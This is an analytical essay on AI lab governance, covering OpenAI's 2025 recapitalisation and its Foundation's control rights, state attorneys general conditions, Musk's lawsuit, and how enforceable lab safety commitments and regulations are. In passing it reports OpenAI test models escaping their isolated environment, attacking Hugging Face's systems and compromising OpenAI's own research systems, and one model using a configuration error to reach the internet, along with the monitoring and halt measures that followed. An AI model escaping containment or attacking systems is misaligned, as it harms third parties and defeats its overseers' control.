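OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to pay for compute, it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors such as Microsoft could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Frazier (2025) quotes in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit."

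In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, the nonprofit's directors decided that it would keep control, as OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter. OpenAI completed the revised plan, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

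The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI employees who opposed the change.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control | It managed the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | It appoints the directors and can halt releases |
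| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a possible later addition |

### What the Foundation owns and whom it appoints

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalisation closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half of the company, because it was giving up its claim on the enormous profits that AGI might bring (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). Outsiders can't determine whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI has not published the details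 of the old profit caps or the warrant. New investors have since reduced the Foundation's share. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation now owns about 22%, worth some $190 billion, if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 was all for newly issued shares.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares that only it holds, not from that percentage. These shares, which OpenAI calls Class N, give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them at any time. They are nearly the opposite of Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no general vote.

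Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted 22% of the shares against a removal, its opponents would need about 86% of the rest. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards consist mostly of the same people. In September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance." But the nine have to supervise themselves, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Several also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and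 two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. If most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, their power to appoint the company's board would protect them from shareholders but would not protect the mission.

Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. Court documents in Musk's lawsuit show that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The old nonprofit board needed only a simple majority. With eight such directors, at least six would have to agree, so three could block Altman's dismissal. The Foundation could first replace the directors who objected, but it would have to do so openly, which would give Altman's supporters time to organise.

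### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and put Altman on it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee is now part of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

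Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence against the claim by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted, and a short delay costs far less than the six-month halt in the test case. The test case also involves a model that customers already use. The committee's agreed powers explicitly include halting a release but not withdrawing a product, so it would probably have to argue that withdrawal was one of the "mitigation measures" it may require.

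A committee of part-time directors also has to know when to act. In July 2026, OpenAI models still under test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. In June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but had advised that stopping it "was not required." Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier problems, and no sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The committee's power to halt releases is little use when a model does damage before release, but the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have acted if somebody had told it in time.

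In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later tested frontier models for the US government (OpenAI Foundation). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the appointment makes the committee more likely to understand what managers show it, but helps less with what they leave out.

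### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. Under state law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in that state. Both agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation if OpenAI accepted a long list of conditions, most of which are the same in the two states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller list.

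| Condition | Who could enforce it, and how |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps its Class N rights, and the company keeps the nonprofit's mission | The Foundation can refuse any change. If it means to agree, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, which leaves them time to go to court |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's charter. The Foundation can replace directors who break it, and the attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors if they tolerate a breach |
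| The safety committee has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions | The Foundation can enforce its contract with the company. California can enforce the promise to have such a contract |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | California can sue, but the company's own board judges who is independent |
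| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its senior managers meet California's officials every quarter | California can sue. Critics can also use the report as evidence |

California has the simplest route to enforcement because OpenAI signed the memorandum, agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes, and can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware's attorney general would rely mainly on her authority over charities and on the conditions attached to her decision. Both states relied on information from OpenAI, so they could reopen the matter if that information proved false.

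The states can exercise most of these rights over the company only through the Foundation. To force the company to withdraw a model they thought dangerous, officials in either state would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty or that OpenAI had broken a condition. "Safety and security" has no published definition, so a court might first have to decide whether the term covers, for example, a military contract.

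The attorneys general probably had more influence before they approved the deal than they have now. In 2025 OpenAI needed their consent before SoftBank's year-end deadline, so they could change the plan without suing. To enforce the conditions now, they would have to take a rich company to court while it kept selling the model in dispute. California also has an interest in keeping OpenAI, which promised in the same memorandum to stay and hire more people there. The states may regain some influence if OpenAI lists its shares, which its finance chief has told staff will happen by 2027. Issuing new shares with a vote on directors would generally require the Foundation's approval, and the attorneys general would have to be notified of any real reduction in the Foundation's own rights.

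### Who may sue over a purpose

Normally only a charity's directors and the state attorney general have standing (the right to bring a case) if the charity abandons its purpose. Members of the public who think it has done so usually can't sue, unlike customers who don't get what they paid for. Tallarita thinks attorneys general are too busy and short of staff to police nonprofits closely.

Public benefit corporations don't solve this problem. In Delaware, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a listing would allow many more people to sue. They would seldom win, because Delaware courts defer heavily to directors.

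Anthropic's trust has a similar gap. Its legal advisers have said that the trustees can be sued by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but unsafe strategy.

Tallarita argues that a founder cannot avoid the problem by writing the purpose into a detailed contract, because no contract can say which chief executive to hire, when to dismiss one, or how to balance safety against business in a situation nobody has foreseen. This is also the argument for residual control rights. Tallarita would therefore give outsiders the legal power and a strong incentive to challenge the board, but admits that such an arrangement may be impossible to design.

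### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its purpose as a donor. He sued in 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would mean that OpenAI could use them only for the charitable purpose he had in mind. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money had come with no conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

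Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up their gains to the nonprofit. Michigan Public put those gains at up to $150 billion, while Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* gives a figure of more than $180 billion.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had to show that the harm occurred after a cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only with Microsoft's 2023 investment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early on this ground and left the question to a jury,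 according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and she thought plenty of evidence supported this finding.

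Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, or whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. The case shows that time limits suit this kind of complaint poorly. A charity may change through many small steps that each look defensible. Someone who sues after an early step can prove little, but by the time the change is obvious, the time limit may have started running years before.

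### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this kind of gradual change "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They used the term for the tendency of listed companies to give up social aims even when their shareholders share those aims.

Here is their argument with invented numbers. A company could raise its share price from $100 to $110 by polluting a river. A woman who owns one share would give up $50 to keep the river clean if the choice were hers alone. A bidder who plans to pollute offers every shareholder $110. She thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her decision will settle the outcome, so she values the pollution her refusal might prevent at 5 cents. If the bid succeeds without her, refusing costs her $10. She sells, and so do others who reason the same way, even if they all want a clean river.

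She would behave differently in a vote on whether to pollute. Her vote matters only if it is decisive, so she would compare $10 with $50 and vote against polluting. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such policies.

Directors who fear a takeover may let the company pollute before anyone bids, to keep the share price too high to attract a bidder. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. A founder who wants to prevent this can write the social aim into the charter, keep shares with extra votes, or give control to a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of these measures, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

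The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that in this way the two labs guarded against the wrong group. When it appeared in 2025, both were private companies without many small shareholders and with little risk of a hostile takeover. The pressure for profit came from the employees and suppliers whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders."

The chapter considers two remedies. The first is to give staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals, as judged by an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some harms may appear much later. The second is to pay staff in cash instead of shares, using money borrowed on terms that cancel the debt if the lab keeps to its purpose, but few investors would lend on those terms.

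The chapter is right about who defeated OpenAI's board, but that doesn't show that weakening shareholders was a mistake. If investors had elected the directors in 2023, they could have replaced the board without any threat from the staff. A board seems to need protection from shareholders, even though that protection isn't enough. It also matters more now that Anthropic has listed its shares and OpenAI plans to. The takeover mechanism that Hart and Zingales described would mostly fail at OpenAI, because a bidder who bought every share on the market still couldn't appoint a director while the Foundation kept its Class N shares.

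The Foundation itself could still drift from its purpose. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. By comparison, in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its warrant pays only after exceptional growth, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the Foundation favour speed over caution.

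Defenders of the 2025 settlement reply that it is much stronger than the plan it replaced. Aprill takes this view, and even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring is contrary to OpenAI's purpose, calls the result a substantial improvement. Under the December 2024 plan, nobody responsible for the mission could have stopped a release, and the attorneys general would have had almost no say over the business. The comparison is sound, but it does not answer the chapter's objection. The conditions govern what directors may consider, but do not stop employees or suppliers from leaving. They are also weaker than the 2019 rules, which put the mission first in every decision and did not save the board in 2023.

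### If staff and suppliers opposed the Foundation

Suppose the safety committee orders the six-month halt, and most of the staff and the main suppliers want it reversed.

| What OpenAI needs | Could the Foundation keep it from its opponents? |
|---|---|
| Weights and code | From departing staff, yes. Microsoft has a licence until 2032 |
| The ChatGPT brand and customer contracts | Yes, but customers can leave |
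| Seats on the company's board | Yes |
| Consent to a merger or a sale of major assets | Yes |
| Researchers | No |
| Compute | Only while OpenAI pays for it |
| Money | In part, since the Foundation's wealth would shrink with the share price |

The weights and the brand belong to the company, so the Foundation would have to act through the directors it appoints. If they refused to carry out the halt, the Foundation could replace them. But nine people sit on both boards, so a refusal would probably mean the Foundation's own board was divided.

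Money would be harder to find. The Foundation would have to sell its shares during a staff revolt, when few buyers would offer anything near their $190 billion paper value. The full $190 billion would pay for four or five one-gigawatt campuses at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, but OpenAI has promised its compute suppliers far more than that.

The new rule that directors may consider only the mission would give the halt some legal protection, because directors couldn't lawfully end it on the grounds that shareholders, including the staff, were losing money. But they could still consider whether the mission would suffer if the researchers left and built the same model for a less careful employer, which was one of the better arguments for giving way in 2023.

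An attorney general could help by asking a court to stop the company from selling its assets or ending the halt unlawfully. The directors could then tell the staff that the decision was no longer entirely the board's. But no court would order researchers to keep working. The Foundation's consent rights might not stop a licence-and-hire deal either, because the memorandum mentions mergers and sales of material assets but not ordinary licences.

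The Foundation can therefore prevent OpenAI from releasing a model much more easily than it can get the next one built. How much that matters depends on what the mission requires. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the attorneys general made the company adopt, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Foundation could keep that promise even if OpenAI's researchers had left, by having the company give its weights and code to the other project. The promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it probably isn't legally binding. But it would help directors willing to accept a much smaller OpenAI argue that they were still serving the company's purpose.

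## Who can make safety commitments binding

OpenAI's promise to assist a competing project is one of many commitments labs have made to test, restrict, delay or pay for something for the sake of safety. Such a commitment resembles an incomplete contract whose gaps one side fills. The lab writes it, decides what it means in difficult cases, and can usually rewrite it.

Members of the public can rarely sue over a broken safety promise, because courts generally enforce a promise only for people who gave something in return or were harmed by relying on it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Since Anthropic listed, its shareholders can also sue over false statements about safety that led them to overpay for shares. But they would have to show that they lost money, and a lab may break a safety promise because doing so is profitable.

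### When a promise enforces itself

People often keep promises that no court would enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, study relational contracts, which are informal agreements that people keep because they value the future relationship. Suppose a buyer promises a supplier a bonus for good work, and both can see whether the work is good but neither could prove it in court. The buyer is tempted to take the work and keep the bonus. In the model, a supplier who has been cheated never trusts that buyer again, so the buyer pays only if:

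bonus ≤ (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without trust) ÷ interest rate

Dividing by the interest rate turns a loss that recurs every year into a single sum today.

The same calculation applies to a lab. Suppose breaking a safety promise would save it $1 billion, and being trusted is worth $300 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that trust is worth $3 billion today, so the lab keeps its promise. If the lab expects the next few years to settle the competition between labs, it may discount later profits much more heavily. At a rate of 40%, trust is worth only $750 million, so the lab breaks its promise. It also breaks its promise at the 10% rate if outsiders have only a 20% chance of finding out, because the expected loss is then $600 million. This last case goes beyond the model, in which both sides always see what happened.

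Baker and colleagues also find that ownership affects the temptation to cheat. A buyer who owns the asset can refuse to pay the bonus and still keep what the supplier made with it, whereas a buyer whose supplier owns the asset has to negotiate a price for the goods. A lab's safety team is in the weaker position because it works on chips the lab controls. If the lab had handed some of its chips to an independent research institute, it would have to buy them back. But an outside owner has a reason to please other customers, so the institute might choose research that impressed its other funders over research the lab needed.

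Most of the people a safety promise is meant to protect have nothing the lab needs, so they can't respond to a breach by withholding it, as a cheated supplier could. They depend on someone else to punish the lab.

| Possible enforcer | Information | Motive | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The most detailed, though each person sees only part | Many fear the models, but most also own shares and want to keep their jobs | Their work |
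| The state | What labs report and what investigators can demand | Officials want to protect the public, but also want economic growth and military power | Permission to sell or train models, and government contracts |
| Compute suppliers | How much compute a lab uses, but little about what it does with it | They fear scandal and liability, but earn money from use and often own shares in the lab | Chips and data centres |

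### OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find a way to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years." The announcement did not specify how much compute that was or when in the four years the team would get it, and it left unclear whether other teams' safety work counted toward the 20%.

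OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

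US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), and it said it would. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company described the pledge as 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. That description is broad enough to include work by other teams, and the original four years don't end until July 2027, so outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach. The pledge has also become easier to keep. If OpenAI's compute has grown tenfold since 2023, 20% of the 2023 amount is only 2% of what it has now.

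The theory would have predicted trouble because product teams wanted the same chips immediately, outsiders couldn't measure how OpenAI divided them, and the safety team couldn't take its share elsewhere. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, although another said it had been poor from the start. The team had relied on Sutskever's standing to argue for its compute, and he lost that standing in November 2023.

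Leike resigned and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI kept attracting customers and investors, so any harm it suffered from the broken trust is hard to see in its growth.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of danger and the precautions each required, and the company promised to pause training or delay release if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic's board could revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so neither the trust nor anybody outside the company could veto a change.

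The company revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it made the requirements more flexible and admitted some minor failures to comply with the first version. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level of models to exclude theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development. According to Time, the company now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safety measures.

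The promise was easiest to keep in 2023, when no model was close to the dangerous levels and Anthropic had few sales to lose. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in more than $5 billion a month, so each month of delay could cost billions. A lab under that pressure has a strong reason to revise a promise shortly before it would have to act on it, and the May 2025 change came at such a time. Some revisions also reflect what developers have learned, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test for many of the dangers the policy described.

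Anthropic announced these changes openly and gave its reasons, whereas OpenAI's safety team learned that it wouldn't get its chips when its requests were refused. Anthropic's openness probably preserved some trust. But a policy that a company can weaken by announcing a change can protect the public only as long as the embarrassment of the announcement would outweigh the burden of keeping the stricter version.

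### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's conduct after its models attacked Hugging Face is better evidence that labs will sometimes accept delays and extra expense for safety. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest training run on hold. It introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the monitored work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

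The monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has since set up a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

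No outsider is known to have forced OpenAI to stop, but the company had an unusually strong incentive to do so. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge, so another escape would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, and its models had also compromised its own research systems. The August pause was less disruptive than it might have been because other models used most of the compute it freed. Both pauses were far shorter than the six-month halt in the test case, and neither involved withdrawing a product from customers.

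OpenAI also kept control of the rules. During the August pause it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that labs should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that airlines and nuclear plants use. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star," which is not a commitment anyone can enforce.

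On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but training had resumed four weeks earlier.

### What staff know and whom they can tell

Employees are often the first to learn of a broken promise. According to the same lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees couldn't make the company act on their warning, and the public learned of it only after the damage.

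Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company had another reason to worry about security, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

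The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other labs to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

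Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because the two sides may disagree about what counts as sensitive. No policy can list every fact an employee may share with an outside evaluator, and the employer usually decides the doubtful cases. The three said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since the other employees can't check it either.

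The law would probably not have protected them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report a problem inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He added that it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A company needs to keep model designs from competitors and spies, and an employee can't be sure who else will read a message to a friend at another organisation.

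Groups such as METR and Redwood have more people who can interpret a strange result from a training run than most government offices do. A lab could name an outside evaluator in advance and give its employees a written right to speak to the evaluator. Employees would then know which disclosures were safe, and the lab would know where its information was going.

Employees could also act together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were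 asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

The signatories addressed the government instead of their employers, and they did not threaten to resign. Some of them ran the companies. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement therefore put little pressure on any particular lab to keep a promise. It is better evidence that many people inside the labs would accept a slowdown if it applied to their competitors too.

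### Why labs ask for rules they won't adopt alone

The signatories wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, two labs each choose to slow down or race, and the invented numbers show how much one lab values each outcome.

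| | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 8 | 2 |
| This lab races | 10 | 4 |

Each lab gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if they both slowed down. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other lab did. So an executive can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely ask for a law that would require every lab to slow down.

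Anthropic's position fits this pattern. Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but do the rest of what it calls pacing only if the whole industry did. In August, when OpenAI paused, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But a lab risks little by asking for a law when none is close to passing, so its support means more once there is a bill that would burden it.

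### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

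California's SB 53 lets labs decide most of what their frameworks commit them to. A lab can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and EU law, states that OpenAI will update it as its processes and legal requirements change. SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a lab to break a commitment secretly, but does much less to stop the lab from openly adopting a weaker one.

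Even a legally binding commitment can be disputed if its wording is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

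Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which might worry it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has rules similar to California's. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which relies mainly on disclosure.

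The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives labs a detailed way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that refuses must satisfy the law another way.

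Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. It can also demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers come closest to the authority a regulator would need to order the six-month halt. But they apply to the European market, so a lab could keep training the model elsewhere and selling it outside Europe. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use them against a major American lab, especially if the US government objects.

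Officials depend on labs for information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested about its security incidents (Office of Representative Casar (2026)). A member of Congress writing alone can't compel an answer, but California's attorney general can, and he sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the time it dismissed the three researchers. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such investigations usually begin after an incident, too late to prevent the damage.

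### Dario Amodei's proposals

Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit them to outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

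Evaluators inside labs would reduce the state's dependence on what companies choose to report. A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce than a duty to have adequate safeguards, because an inspector can check a date. The law would still have to define "much stronger." The power to block training matters most, because it would give the government the right to decide in situations that neither the law nor the lab's policy had foreseen. Labs keep that right for themselves when they write their own commitments.

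David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can afford testing and delays more easily than a smaller competitor can, and it would help define what regulators treat as normal. But Anthropic would also give the government a power that could stop its own training. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, made a similar request on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, calling for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do.

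Whether the public should want the government to have this power depends on what officials would use it for and whether they would listen to the evaluators.

### Why compute suppliers may not want to police labs

Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that regulators could enforce rules through the companies that rent out chips. These companies could keep records of large training runs, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and withdraw compute from customers who break the rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models.

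For a frontier lab, a safety condition in the compute contract is more relevant than identity checks. For example, the supplier could suspend the lab's capacity if the lab began training a model before an independent evaluator had approved the model's safeguards. Identity checks would help most with unknown customers, and Google and Amazon already know who Anthropic is.

Compute suppliers have limited information for enforcing safety commitments. They can see how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and roughly how the machines communicate, which may be enough to recognise a very large training run. They can't easily tell what the model has learned or how it behaved in a test. Labs have good reason not to share this information, because several suppliers sell competing models.

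Suppliers also have a financial reason not to intervene. If a supplier charges a lab $100 million a month for compute, suspending the lab for six months would cost the supplier $600 million, less whatever other customers paid for the chips, while most of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. Google and Amazon would also lose money on their Anthropic shares if they suspended Anthropic. A supplier that acted on a mistaken suspicion could be sued by the lab and lose its other customers' trust.

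A minimum-payment clause solves only part of this problem. It protects the supplier's income if the lab halts its own work, but a supplier that cuts off capacity without a contractual right would be in breach. The contract could instead let the supplier suspend service for safety reasons and still collect the minimum. That would remove its reason to ignore a danger but might make it too eager to find one, because a supplier with its own models would be paid while a competitor was unable to work.

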